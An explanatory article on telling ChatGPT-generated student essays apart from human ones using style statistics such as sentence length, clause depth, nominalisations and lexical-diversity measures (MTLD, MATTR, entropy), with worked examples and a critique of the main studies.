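# Detecting AI-generated essays from style statistics: sentence length, vocabulary and discourse markers

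## What is being compared, and how the main study was done

Large language models are programs that write by predicting one word after another. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, students have been able to use one to produce a finished essay in about a minute. These essays read fluently, and even experienced teachers cannot reliably recognise them. On average, though, they differ from students' essays in countable features, including words per sentence, variety of vocabulary, modal verbs (like "can", "might" and "should"), phrases like "I think", and linking words like "however". Style statistics are measures of such features that a program computes without interpreting the text's meaning.

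Stylometry, the measurement of writing habits, was used to work out who wrote a text long before chatbots existed. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) lists measures that include the frequency of function words ("the", "of", "but"), vocabulary richness and readability scores. A scholar with a disputed text can usually compare it with other writing by the suspected author. Much of the difficulty with style statistics arises because a teacher with a suspicious essay often has nothing comparable and relies on averages of what students or ChatGPT tend to write.

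### Why count at all

Plagiarism software looks for passages that also occur in other documents, which a teacher can then open. In Times Higher Education's *Inside the post-ChatGPT scramble to create AI essay detectors* (2023), Tomáš Foltýnek, a computer scientist at Masaryk University, recalled an undergraduate whose essay on Apple had a 30 per cent overlap with other texts, according to the plagiarism checker Turnitin. Her university treated this as cheating, but the overlaps were only a few words each, and comparing the texts was enough to clear her. A chatbot's essay is new text with "no source document to verify," as Foltýnek put it, so neither the accuser nor the accused can make that comparison.

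A teacher can check a count of style features. If a program reports one modal verb in 400 words, anyone can confirm it by hand. El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection*, argue for countable features on similar grounds. Most detectors are black boxes, programs that learn from examples and return a verdict without readable reasons, and the explanations that researchers extract from them afterwards are hard for non-experts to interpret. Counting also requires only a word list, some code to split a text into sentences and perhaps a free grammar parser, with no access to the chatbot. But a count does not show who wrote the essay, since some students use few modal verbs too.

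Detectors that use word probabilities feed the essay to a language model and measure how well the model predicts each next word. The result is usually summarized as perplexity, which is low for predictable text. A teacher cannot see these probabilities by reading the essay. Watermarks are statistical patterns that a developer builds into a chatbot's output as it is written. *Limits of LLM Text Detectors in Education* (Gehring and Paaßen, 2025) does not cover them because editing can often weaken them and the widely deployed models do not use them.

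### The 270 essays

The main study of style statistics in student essays is *A large-scale comparison of human-written versus ChatGPT-generated essays* (Herbold, Hautli-Janisz and colleagues, *Scientific Reports*, October 2023). For each of 90 topics, such as whether schools should teach students to cooperate or to compete, the study compared a student's essay with one by ChatGPT running GPT-3.5 and one by ChatGPT running GPT-4. Both models are now several generations old.

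The student essays came from an existing collection, described in *Annotating Argument Components and Relations in Persuasive Essays* (Stab and Gurevych, 2014). Stab and Gurevych drew 90 essays at random from the writing-feedback section of Essay Forum, a website where students post their work while they prepare for standardised tests. They read every essay and replaced four that had serious language flaws or were not written in an argumentative style. Nobody could have used ChatGPT in 2014, so the label "human" is certain for all 90.

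Herbold and colleagues describe the student writers as non-native speakers of English and infer from the essay topics that they were in grades 11 to 13, and so at least 16 years old. The researchers also suppose that the essays are above average for non-native writers, because native speakers on the forum had helped with at least one round of revision. That seems doubtful, because Stab and Gurevych describe essays that students posted to get feedback, which suggests the essays are drafts from before they received help.

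The researchers generated all the AI essays with a single prompt, "Write an essay with about 200 words on", followed by the topic. They entered it into the browser version of ChatGPT of 22 March 2023, with no examples or further instructions. They asked for 200 words because ChatGPT tended to exceed the requested length, typically writing more than 400 words when asked for 300. The AI essays still averaged 248 words for GPT-3.5 and 254 for GPT-4, while the students' essays averaged 339.

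The 111 teachers who rated the essays did not know where any of them came from. On a scale from 0 to 6, they gave the students' essays an average of 3.69, GPT-3.5's 4.36 and GPT-4's 4.68. So any differences in the style statistics are not due to poor writing by the models.

Every topic occurs once in each group, so the choice of topics cannot explain a difference between the groups, but the choice of students and prompts can. The students were learners of English practising for tests, and the models were answering a bare request for a short essay. A native speaker at university might score differently on every measure, and so might GPT-4 with a longer prompt.

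Terčon and Dobrovoljc (2025), in *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text*, surveyed 44 studies that compare machine text with human text, 10 of which looked at essays. Of the 44, 25 used GPT-3.5 and only 15 covered more than one family of models. One study named its model only as "ChatGPT", and Terčon and Dobrovoljc had to assume that this meant GPT-3.5. They warn that most findings could apply primarily to GPT-3.5. Only 9 studies used more than one prompt, and none of those 9 set out to compare the language that different prompts produce. Three of the 44 did not give their prompt.

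Herbold's article uses the potentially misleading label "ChatGPT-3" for ChatGPT with GPT-3.5. The original GPT-3 was an earlier model that lacked the later training on human-written material that made GPT-3.5 suitable for a chat service.

### Making counts comparable

The students wrote about a third more words than either model, so comparing raw counts would be misleading. An essay of 350 words with seven modal verbs and one of 250 words with five both have two modal verbs per 100 words. Researchers therefore divide counts by the length of the texts before comparing them. El Attar and colleagues, for example, divide by the number of tokens (words and punctuation marks).

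Some studies divide by the number of sentences instead, which introduces a different distortion. Suppose two 300-word essays each contain six modal verbs, but one has 12 sentences and the other has 20. Both have two modal verbs per 100 words, but the first has 0.5 per sentence and the second has 0.3, only because the second essay's sentences are shorter.

Herbold and colleagues report their averages without units. The students' average of 0.57 for discourse markers (words that link statements) looks like a rate per sentence, but their 10.84 for modal verbs is too high to be one. It is probably a count per essay, in which case part of the students' lead over the models on modal verbs comes from their essays being longer.

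Dividing the number of different words by the total number of words is not enough to compare vocabulary across texts of different lengths. Words repeat more as a text gets longer, so this ratio falls even when the writer's vocabulary stays the same. Herbold and colleagues therefore used MTLD, a measure of lexical diversity (how varied the vocabulary is) that depends much less on text length.

### Seven measures and forty-two tests

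The main study computed seven measures for each essay, including MTLD. Two others measure sentence complexity, one by the depth of a sentence's grammatical tree and the other by its clauses. The remaining four count nominalisations (nouns made from verbs, such as "development"), modal verbs, discourse markers and epistemic markers, which are phrases such as "in my opinion" that show how far the writer stands behind a claim. For each measure, the study compared the students with GPT-3.5, the students with GPT-4, and the two models with each other.

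The test was the Wilcoxon rank-sum test. It puts the 180 essays of two groups into a single order, from the lowest value to the highest, gives each essay its rank, and adds up the ranks of each group. If the groups do not differ, the two sums should come out about equal. The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as wide as the one in the data. Only the order of the essays counts, so one freakish essay cannot decide the result, and the values need not follow a bell curve. (A caption in the article names the signed-rank test, a procedure for matched pairs. The description of the methods names the rank-sum test, and so does the list of software.)

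The study made three comparisons on each of seven measures and each of the teachers' seven rating criteria, which gives 42 tests. If the groups did not differ at all, the usual threshold of p < 0.05 would still produce about two false positives. The Holm-Bonferroni correction keeps the probability of even one false positive across all 42 tests at no more than 5 per cent. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, multiplies the smallest by 42, the next by 41 and so on, and stops at the first product that reaches 0.05. Only the results before that point count as significant.

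### The size of a difference

A small p-value is a reason to think that a difference is real, but it does not reveal whether the difference is large, and with enough essays a trivial gap becomes significant. Cohen's d measures the size. The primer *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* gives the formula for two separate groups:

d = (M₁ − M₂) / s, where s = √( [(n₁ − 1)·SD₁² + (n₂ − 1)·SD₂²] / (n₁ + n₂ − 2) )

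M₁ and M₂ are the two groups' averages, SD₁ and SD₂ are their standard deviations (how widely the essays in each group scatter around their average), and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of essays. The value d is the gap between the averages in units of s, the pooled standard deviation, which allows comparison between studies that used different scales.

If 20 student essays average 18 words per sentence with a standard deviation of 5, and 20 chatbot essays average 21 with a standard deviation of 3, the pooled variance is (19 × 25 + 19 × 9) / 38 = 17. Its square root is about 4.1, so d = (18 − 21) / 4.1, or about −0.73. The minus sign means only that the second group has the higher average. Herbold and colleagues put the students first, so a positive d in their results means that the feature is more common or higher in student essays. They call values from 0.2 small, from 0.5 medium, from 0.8 large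 and from 1.2 very large. Even when d is large, a cutoff between the two averages would put many essays in the wrong group.

The journal's table of effect sizes contains a misprint. The second and third columns are both headed as comparisons of "ChatGPT-3" with "ChatGPT-4", but the second column compares the students with GPT-4. The heading is correct in the preprint, *AI, write an essay for me*, which Herbold, Hautli-Janisz and colleagues (2023) posted in April of that year. The second column's value for modal verbs, 1.08, confirms this, since it is the d calculated from the students' 10.84 (standard deviation 5.30) and GPT-4's 6.12 (standard deviation 3.18).

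### Scoring a detector

Cohen's d measures the difference between two groups of essays, but a teacher has to judge a single essay. A detector turns that essay's statistics into a score and flags the essay if the score passes a threshold. The false positive rate is the share of human-written essays that the detector wrongly flags as AI-generated, and the true positive rate is the share of AI-generated essays that it flags. Times Higher Education reported that OpenAI's early detector was likely to mislabel human writing 9 per cent of the time. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 18 of 200 human-written essays.

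The true positive rate and the false positive rate tend to rise and fall together as the detector's threshold changes. Suppose three AI essays score 90, 70 and 40, and three human essays score 60, 30 and 20. With a threshold of 35, the detector flags all three AI essays (a true positive rate of 100 per cent) and one human essay (a false positive rate of 33 per cent). With a threshold of 65, it flags no human essays but misses the AI essay that scored 40.

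AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures a detector's performance without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a random AI essay scores higher than a random human one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the example, the AI essay scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs of one AI essay and one human essay, so the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. The rank-sum test is based on the same count, which would cover 90 × 90 = 8,100 pairs for two of Herbold's groups.

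AUC covers every threshold, including those no school would accept. Gehring and Paaßen also report the true positive rate at the threshold where the false positive rate is 5 per cent, because educational institutions typically want to avoid false accusations. In a class of 30 honest students, that rate would still mean one or two wrongly flagged essays.

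## Sentence counts, words per sentence and sentence complexity

In the main study, the students' essays averaged 18.98 sentences, GPT-3.5's 12.40 and GPT-4's 13.08. Most of this difference comes from the prompt. Herbold and colleagues asked ChatGPT for about 200 words, and its essays were about a quarter shorter than the students'. Per 100 words, the students wrote 5.6 sentences, GPT-3.5 wrote 5.0 and GPT-4 wrote 5.2.

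A different prompt can reverse the order. Liu and Liu (2025), in *A comparative analysis of syntactic complexity in argumentative essays from rhetorical perspective*, asked GPT-4o mini, a small model that was free to use in ChatGPT, for essays of 200 to 300 words, the same range that 73 American students had been given. The model's essays averaged 272 words and the students' 213. *AI-generated Essays* (2024) reports on models asked for about 500 words. GPT-4o and Google's Gemini went slightly over, and Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, averaged 460. A sentence count therefore mostly reflects the requested length.

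Words per sentence adjusts for essay length. The table shows it alongside the other sentence measures from the main study, with standard deviations in brackets where the article gives them.

| | Students | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words per essay | 339.13 | 247.96 | 253.70 |
| Sentences per essay | 18.98 | 12.40 | 13.08 |
| Words per sentence, as published | 18.60 | 20.31 | 19.57 |
| Total words divided by total sentences | 17.9 | 20.0 | 19.4 |
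| Depth of the dependency tree | 5.72 (0.80) | 6.18 (0.76) | 5.94 (0.54) |
| Clauses | 1.81 (0.57) | 2.31 (0.50) | 2.08 (0.42) |
| Nominalisations | 1.06 (0.51) | 1.56 (0.63) | 1.73 (0.49) |

GPT-3.5's sentences are on average 1.71 words longer than the students', and GPT-4's are 0.97 words longer. A teacher would not notice these differences while reading. The article reports words per sentence only as a descriptive statistic, without a standard deviation or significance test, so Cohen's d cannot be calculated from it.

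Dividing total words by total sentences gives lower figures than the published ones, probably because the published ones are averages of each essay's own average. For example, if one essay has 200 words in 10 sentences and another has 200 words in 20, their averages are 20 and 10, and the average of those is 15. Dividing the 400 total words by the 30 total sentences gives 13.3, because the essay with more sentences has more weight. Dividing the totals gives a lower result whenever essays with many sentences tend to have short ones. It lowers the students' figure by 0.7 words, GPT-3.5's by 0.3 and GPT-4's by 0.2, which widens the gap between the students and GPT-4 from 1.0 to 1.5 words.

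Counting punctuation affects sentence length even more. Herbold and colleagues also report an average of 388 tokens per student essay, presumably more than the word count because tokens include punctuation marks. That makes 20.4 tokens per sentence, about 2.6 more than the 17.9 words, which is a larger difference than the gap between the students and GPT-3.5. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* measures sentence length in tokens, so its averages are not comparable with those in the table.

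### Where a sentence ends

A program has to split the text into sentences before it can count them. The simplest rule, which *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) uses, is to cut at every full stop, question mark and exclamation mark. This rule turns "Dr. Lee spent 3.5 per cent more, e.g. on books." into five sentences averaging about two words. Better splitters, such as the sent_tokenize function in the Python library NLTK, recognise common abbreviations. The parser in spaCy, the library that Herbold's team used to analyse grammar, places the boundaries according to the grammatical structure of the text.

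Sentence splitters can't correct a writer's punctuation. If a student joins three statements with commas, the program counts one very long sentence. A heading without a full stop may become part of the sentence below it. Bulleted lists need their own rule. Harris, Krikorian and colleagues treated a list of items as one sentence when they compared college students' work with texts by GPT-4 and Google's Bard in *Stylistics Comparison of Human and AI Writing*. Grammar tools have a related weakness. Châu and Bulté point out in *A comparison of automated and manual analyses of syntactic complexity* that developers built and tested these tools for texts by advanced learners, and many student essays are by weaker ones.

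### Depth, clauses and nominalisations

Sentences of equal length can differ greatly in structure. A dependency parser is a program that links each word in a sentence to the word it depends on, forming a tree with the main verb at the root. *SWIM* (Do, Kontak and Sachan, 2026) defines a sentence's depth as the largest number of links between the root and any word, and averages it over the sentences of an essay. "Teachers praise cooperation, and students usually enjoy it" has eight words and a depth of 2. "Teachers praise the value of cooperation between students" also has eight words, but its depth is 5, because a chain of links runs from "praise" through "value", "of", "cooperation" and "between" to "students".

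The article on the main study is inconsistent about depth. The text reports no significant difference between the students and GPT-3.5, but the results table gives p = 0.001 and d = −0.59 for that comparison. The table is more credible, since the published averages and standard deviations give a d of −0.59, and a gap that large between groups of 90 essays is very unlikely to miss significance. In the table, the difference between the students and GPT-4 falls just short of significance (p = 0.055), and the same calculation gives d = −0.32 for it. The two models do not differ significantly from each other (p = 0.105).

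*Syntactic Complexity Convergence in Dialogue* (2026) notes that longer sentences tend to have deeper trees, so depth also partly measures the same thing as words per sentence. The three groups come in the same order on both measures, with the students lowest and GPT-3.5 highest. A detector that added the two together would count much of the same evidence twice.

The clause measure has the same order again and larger gaps: d is −0.93 for the students against GPT-3.5 and −0.54 against GPT-4. Herbold and colleagues counted several kinds of subordinate clause, and also conjuncts, which are the items that follow the first one in a series with "and" or "or". In the usual labelling a conjunct can be a clause, but it can also be a single noun. Take these two sentences:

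- "Although competition motivates some students, schools should teach cooperation because employers value it."
- "Cooperation builds trust, patience and respect."

The top sentence has three clauses, and the bottom one has a single clause containing a list. If the program counted every conjunct, as the article's description implies, both sentences score 2. The stricter count used by Do and colleagues, one for the main clause and one for each dependent clause, gives 3 and 1.

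This matters because chatbots often use lists. *ArguGPT* (2023) found joined phrases much more common in essays by gpt-3.5-turbo and its predecessor text-davinci-003 than in essays by learners of English. Liu and Liu counted 0.44 joined phrases per clause in the body of GPT-4o mini's essays and 0.15 in the body of the American students' essays. The models' higher count of "clauses" in the main study may therefore come partly from lists.

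Nominalisations show the largest differences of the three. "Cooperation leads to an improvement in the performance of students" has three, and "Students perform better when they cooperate" has none. The main study found them by searching for nouns with endings such as "-ion", "-ment" and "-ance". Such a search also tends to count "station" and "moment", which do not come from verbs in any useful sense, and to miss "growth", which comes from "grow".

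The students' average of 1.06 nominalisations is presumably a rate per sentence. GPT-3.5 uses 47 per cent more (d = −0.88) and GPT-4 uses 63 per cent more (d = −1.35), but their sentences are only 9 and 5 per cent longer, so sentence length explains little of the gap. Some of the gap may come from repeating the question. An essay on "Should students be taught to cooperate or to compete?" is likely to use the words "cooperation" and "competition", and Herbold and colleagues observed that ChatGPT's essays open with a general statement built on the main concepts of the topic. Georgiou (2024), in *Differentiating Between Human-Written and AI-Generated Texts Using Automatically Extracted Linguistic Features*, also found more nouns in essays by GPT-4 than in sample essays by professional English teachers, but compared only five essays from each.

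None of these counts measures perceived complexity well. In the main study, teachers' complexity ratings correlated with depth at 0.16, clauses at 0.19 and nominalisations at 0.22, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

### Native speakers and other comparisons

The students in the main study were learners of English. Liu and Liu compared GPT-4o mini with American students and found the opposite difference in words per sentence. Both the model and the students wrote about whether the country should ban smoking in all restaurants, and the model was prompted to write as a competent university student. Two English writing professors then divided each essay into thesis, argument and conclusion, at first without knowing who had written it. A program calculated the measures for each part.

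| | Words per sentence: students | Words per sentence: GPT-4o mini | Clauses per sentence: students | Clauses per sentence: GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thesis | 21.9 | 20.8 | 2.70 | 1.48 |
| Argument | 28.8 | 18.2 | 3.35 | 1.49 |
| Conclusion | 26.8 | 21.7 | 2.96 | 1.17 |

The students' and the model's thesis statements do not differ significantly in words per sentence (p = 0.867). In the argument, the students wrote their longest sentences and the model its shortest, a gap of more than ten words (d is about 2.1). The students lengthened their sentences by adding clauses. One student wrote a 47-word sentence with several clauses to compare customers who breathe smoke for an hour or two with staff who breathe it for a whole shift. A typical sentence by the model was "The lingering smell of smoke can taint the dining experience and cause unease." The model's clauses were longer (12.3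 words in the argument, against the students' 8.7), but it rarely put more than one or two in a sentence.

These results come from one topic and one prompt. Of the 73 students, 13 wrote no thesis and 15 wrote no conclusion, so the comparison is most reliable for the argument section. An average of 28.8 words per sentence is high enough to suggest that some students used too few full stops. Even so, by these figures, a teacher of native speakers who relied on the main study and took long sentences as a sign of ChatGPT would suspect the wrong essays.

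The evidence does not consistently show that learners write shorter sentences than the models and native speakers longer ones. *Lexical diversity, syntactic complexity, and readability* (2025) compared 50 essays by GPT-4 Turbo with 50 that university students in the United Arab Emirates, all non-native speakers, wrote in class under supervision. The learners averaged 23.61 words per T-unit (a main clause with its subordinate clauses), and the model averaged 15.91. But the model used more dependent clauses per T-unit (0.75 against 0.57), which agrees with the main study, whereas GPT-4o mini used far fewer than the Americans. In their survey, Terčon and Dobrovoljc found little agreement on whether people or models write longer sentences, although the AI text was more complex in four of the five studies that reported a difference in complexity.

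The few measurements on newer models do not show that AI text is always complex. Do and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to imitate school pupils with low marks and compared the result with 247 real low-scoring essays. The pupils averaged 3.15 clauses per sentence and a depth of 5.34, while Claude averaged 1.52 and 2.57. Claude had made its essays look weak mainly by adding spelling mistakes and wrong capital letters. Instructions to write like a poor student can thus push an essay's complexity far below the human range, the opposite of the main study's result. *CLEAR* (2025) found that models shortened the sentences when they rewrote people's arguments, some of which came from essays. *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026) found that tree depth in scientific abstracts began to fall after language models arrived.

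### Variation in sentence length

Average sentence length hides how much the sentences vary in length. Suppose text A has five sentences of 18, 22, 20, 17 and 23 words, and text B has five of 6, 34, 15, 32 and 13. Both average 20 words per sentence, but only text A reads as monotonous. The standard deviation (the square root of the average squared distance from the mean) shows the difference, at 2.3 words for text A and 11.0 for text B.

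Real texts show a milder version of this. In *Differentiating ChatGPT-Generated and Human-Written Medical Texts*, a comparison of medical abstracts, people's sentences averaged 16.2 words with a standard deviation of 10.5, and ChatGPT's averaged 15.7 with a standard deviation of 8.3. *Contrasting Linguistic Patterns in Human and LLM-Generated News Text* (2023) found that models' sentences cluster between 10 and 30 tokens, while people's vary more in length. Two studies in Terčon and Dobrovoljc's survey report that sentence lengths vary much less in AI text, and one of them, by Zindela, examined argumentative essays.

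Harris and colleagues compared the shortest and longest sentences in texts by college students and chatbots. The students' shortest sentences averaged 7.51 words and their longest 47.57, a wider range than that of either chatbot. The longest student sentence, by a first-year, had 95 words, while the longest from a chatbot, a list by Bard, had 49. The range is an unreliable measure, though, because one unusually long sentence can determine it. The researchers concede that it would have been better to count the sentences that were five or ten words away from the average. Their student texts also came from many people and several kinds of assignment, which by itself widens the range.

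In the argument sections that Liu and Liu measured, average sentence length varied much more between the students' essays (standard deviation 7.0 words) than between GPT-4o mini's (1.7 words), as one would expect when one model answers the same prompt 73 times. Because this is variation between essays, not within one, it could help a teacher only if there are several suspiciously similar essays to compare.

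Variation in sentence length is hard to measure within a single essay. GPT-4's essays in the main study had about 13 sentences. With so few, the standard deviation has a standard error of roughly 20 per cent, even if the lengths are normally distributed. The gap between people and ChatGPT in the medical abstracts was also about 20 per cent, so a short essay could easily be misclassified by chance.

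### Three meanings of "burstiness"

People describing AI detectors often say that human writing has more "burstiness", a word with at least three meanings. In the oldest sense, a word is bursty if its occurrences cluster, as when "newspaper" appears six times in one paragraph and nowhere else in the essay. *StoryAlign* (2026) traces this idea to work by Church and Gale in 1995 and Katz in 1996.

In discussions of AI detection, burstiness more often means variation in sentence length. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) calculates it as the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. That gives 0.11 for text A and 0.55 for text B. *StoryAlign* also uses sentence lengths, but calculates their kurtosis, which is high when a few sentences are extremely long or short compared with the rest:

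kurtosis = (average of (length − mean)⁴) / (standard deviation)⁴ − 3

Because the formula divides by the standard deviation, the score doesn't reflect the overall amount of variation. Text A scores −1.57 and text B −1.65, so by this measure the monotonous text is slightly burstier.

Burstiness can also mean variation in perplexity, which is how poorly a language model predicts the text. *Can You Detect the Difference?* (2025) calculates a perplexity for each sentence and takes the variance. An essay in which every sentence has 20 words could score high on this measure if a few of its sentences contain surprising phrases.

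Some uses of "burstiness" fit none of the three meanings exactly. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* defines it as the coefficient of variation of word frequencies, which measures how unequally a text uses its different words. This was the most distinctive feature of text from GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI. But the calculation doesn't depend on word order, so shuffling an essay's words would leave its burstiness unchanged.

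## Lexical diversity

The type-token ratio is the number of different words in a text (types) divided by the total number of words (tokens). "A rose is a rose", an example from the computational linguist Michael Covington's website, Covington Innovations, has three types and five tokens, so its ratio is 3/5, or 0.6. Covington calls the ratio "a badly conceived statistic" because it depends on the length of the text. If the phrase continues to "A rose is a rose is a rose", the ratio drops to 3/8, or 0.375, although the vocabulary is the same.

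The same thing happens more slowly in an essay. Suppose the first 100 words contain 65 types, for a ratio of 0.65. The next 100 words also contain 65 types, but 25 of them (such as "the", "of" and "students") have already appeared, so only 40 are new. The ratio for the 200 words is 105/200, or 0.53. If the third 100 words bring 32 new types, it falls to 137/300, or 0.46, even though each stretch of 100 words is equally varied. Students who write 339 words would therefore tend to score lower than a chatbot that writes 250, even with an equally rich vocabulary. Researchers still use the ratio, for example in *Lexical diversity, syntactic complexity, and readability*, which compares GPT-4 Turbo with students in the United Arab Emirates.

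Simple corrections do not remove the effect of text length. Bestgen, in *Measuring Lexical Diversity in Texts*, tested three on essays by learners of English, including one that divides the number of types by the square root of the number of tokens, and all three still depended on length. Measures that in effect cut every text to the same length did much better. MTLD and MATTR, the two that matter most for student essays, both work this way.

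### MTLD

MTLD (the measure of textual lexical diversity) is roughly the number of words a writer gets through before the type-token ratio falls below a fixed level, usually 0.72. A program calculates it as follows:

1. It reads the text from the first word and updates the ratio after each word.
2. From the tenth word on, it checks whether the ratio is below 0.72. When it is, one segment is complete. The program resets its counts to zero, and the next word starts a new segment.
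3. At the end of the text there is usually an unfinished segment, which counts as a fraction: (1 − ratio) / (1 − 0.72). The ratio starts at 1 and has to fall by 0.28, so a leftover stretch with a ratio of 0.86 is half a segment.
4. The program divides the number of words by the number of segments, including the fraction.
5. It repeats the whole procedure from the last word to the first and averages the two results.

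Here is a deliberately repetitive sentence of 25 words: "Cooperation helps students because students who cooperate learn from other students, and students who learn from other students enjoy school more than students who compete." The forward pass begins like this:

| Words read | Latest word | Types so far | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | other | 9 | 0.90 |
| 11 | students | 9 | 0.82 |
| 12 | and | 10 | 0.83 |
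| 13 | students | 10 | 0.77 |
| 14 | who | 10 | 0.71 |

The first segment ends at the fourteenth word. The remaining 11 words contain 10 types, a ratio of 0.91, so they count as 0.09/0.28, or about 0.32 of a segment. The forward score is 25/1.32, or 18.9. In the backward pass, the first segment takes 16 words, and the remaining 9 count as 0.40 of a segment. The backward score is 25/1.40, or 17.9. The sentence's MTLD is the average of the two scores, 18.4.

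Real essays score much higher. The students in the main study averaged 95.72, so their ratio typically took about 96 words to fall below 0.72. At that rate, a 339-word essay has only about three and a half segments. A 254-word GPT-4 essay that scores 109 has little more than two. With so few segments, a few repeated words near the end of one can change a short essay's score considerably.

### Opposite results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

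Herbold and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's vocabulary was less varied than the students' and GPT-4's was more varied. The average MTLD was 95.72 for the students (standard deviation 23.50), 75.68 for GPT-3.5 (12.89) and 108.91 for GPT-4 (20.73). All three differences are significant after the correction for 42 tests.

The effect sizes follow from these figures. Each group has 90 essays, so the pooled standard deviation is the square root of the average of the two squared standard deviations:

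- Students and GPT-3.5: s = √((23.50² + 12.89²) / 2) = 18.95, so d = (95.72 − 75.68) / 18.95 = 1.06
- Students and GPT-4: s = √((23.50² + 20.73²) / 2) = 22.16, so d = (95.72 − 108.91) / 22.16 = −0.60

On this measure, the two versions of ChatGPT differ more from each other than either does from the students. The difference between them (d = −1.93) is the largest effect in the study.

Because GPT-3.5 repeats words more than students do, a teacher might flag every essay that scores below 85.7, the midpoint between the students' average and GPT-3.5's. If the scores roughly follow bell curves, that rule would catch about 78 per cent of GPT-3.5's essays and wrongly flag about 34 per cent of the students'. It would catch only 13 per cent of GPT-4's essays, so it would flag students' essays more than twice as often as GPT-4's. Reversing the rule helps little, because flagging every essay above 102.3,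 the midpoint between the students' average and GPT-4's, would catch about 62 per cent of GPT-4's essays but also 39 per cent of the students' and almost none of GPT-3.5's.

In the main study, teachers' ratings of vocabulary and text linking also correlated only weakly with MTLD (0.12 across all the essays). The teachers rated GPT-3.5 at 4.41 out of 6 and the students at 3.78, although GPT-3.5 had the lower diversity. Careful word choice probably impresses readers more than a low rate of repetition.

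### MATTR

Covington and McFall introduced the moving-average type-token ratio (MATTR). It is the average of the type-token ratios of every 50-word window in a text, starting with words 1 to 50, then words 2 to 51, and so on to the end. A text of N words has N − 49 windows, so a 250-word essay has 201.

A window of five words shows the procedure on a smaller scale. The first eight words of the sentence above are "Cooperation helps students because students who cooperate learn". The first three windows each contain "students" twice, so each has four types and a ratio of 0.8. The last window, "because students who cooperate learn", has five types and a ratio of 1. MATTR is the mean of the four ratios, (0.8 + 0.8 + 0.8 + 1) / 4, or 0.85.

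MATTR hardly depends on the length of the text because every window has the same length. Bestgen cut 188 essays by Asian learners of English to 240 words and then divided them into halves, thirds and quarters. The average MATTR was 0.775 for the full 240 words and 0.774 for the 60-word pieces. But many essays changed rank, so an essay that was more varied than another in 60-word pieces could be less varied in 120-word pieces. MATTR is therefore safer for comparing groups than for comparing two essays.

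Window size also affects what the score means. Covington (2007), in *MATTR User Manual*, recommends windows of 100 words or fewer for detecting repetition and larger ones for estimating the size of a writer's vocabulary. With the usual 50-word window, MATTR mostly reflects whether a writer repeats words close together. Neither MATTR nor MTLD will detect a conclusion that repeats the essay's introduction almost word for word.

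A subtler flaw of MATTR is that it gives less weight to words near the start and end of a text. With a 50-word window, the first word of an essay is in one window and the second is in two. The count reaches 50 at the fiftieth word and falls again over the last 49. Bestgen, in *Estimating Lexical Diversity Using the Moving Average Type-Token Ratio (MATTR)*, shows the effect with a "text" of five words, four of them identical, and a window of three. The score is 0.44 if the odd word comes first or last and 0.67 if it is in the middle. In a 250-word essay, 98 words (39 per cent) have reduced weight, including most of a typical introduction and conclusion. For scoring a whole text, Bestgen prefers a measure called HD-D, which is the average type-token ratio of all possible samples of a fixed size, often 42 words, drawn from anywhere in the text, so every word has the same weight.

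### Word-frequency entropy

Two texts can have the same number of types but distribute their words among them differently. Suppose two eight-word texts each use four types. Text A uses each type twice, while text B uses one type five times and the other three once each. Both have a type-token ratio of 0.5, but text B is more repetitive.

Entropy measures this difference. If pᵢ is the share of the text that the i-th type makes up, then

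H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

In text A each of the four types has a share of 0.25, and the entropy H is 2. In text B one type has a share of 0.625 and the other three have 0.125 each, and H is 1.55. Dividing H by its highest possible value, log₂ of the number of types (here log₂ 4 = 2), gives normalised entropy: 1 for text A and 0.77 for text B. A score of 1 means the writer uses all the types equally often.

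Whether people or models score higher depends on the task. *Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) compares people's answers to sentence-completion questions with those of several models, and the people's answers have the highest normalised entropy. Those short answers come from many people, who each use different words. The entropy of a single essay reflects how much one writer repeats words, and models score higher on it in the study that follows.

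### 240 people and four versions of ChatGPT

Kendro, Maloney and Jarvis (2025), in *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?*, asked 240 people whether it is better to have broad knowledge of many subjects or to specialise in one. The question came from the TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers, and the instructions asked for at least 250 words with specific reasons and examples. Half of the participants were native speakers, and each half included 30 people at each of four levels of education, from high school to doctorate. The researchers gave the same question to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, o4-mini (a small OpenAI model from 2025) and GPT-4.5, 30 times each, and asked for an essay in prose.

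MATTR here is the average number of types in 50 words, and forms of the same word, such as "learn" and "learns", count as one type. The type-token ratios in the table are the average number of types divided by the average number of words.

| | Words per essay | Types per essay | Type-token ratio | Types per 50 words (MATTR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 273 | 131 | 0.48 | 38.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 468 | 213 | 0.46 | 41.3 |
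| GPT-4 | 543 | 263 | 0.49 | 41.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 350 | 207 | 0.59 | 44.2 |
| o4-mini | 501 | 313 | 0.63 | 45.0 |

The plain type-token ratio would have been misleading here. GPT-3.5 scores slightly below the human writers on it, because GPT-3.5's essays are much longer, but clearly above them on MATTR. The same human essays have a ratio of 0.77 in 50-word windows and 0.48 over their full length.

Every model scored higher on MATTR than every group of people. The eight human groups all averaged between 38.3 and 38.7, and neither education nor native language made a significant difference. The gap between people and models was larger for the newer models, at about 1.6 pooled standard deviations for GPT-3.5, 1.7 for GPT-4, 3.2 for GPT-4.5 and 3.6 for o4-mini. These gaps are calculated from the published averages and standard deviations. The two newest models averaged higher than the highest-scoring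 human essay (43.5).

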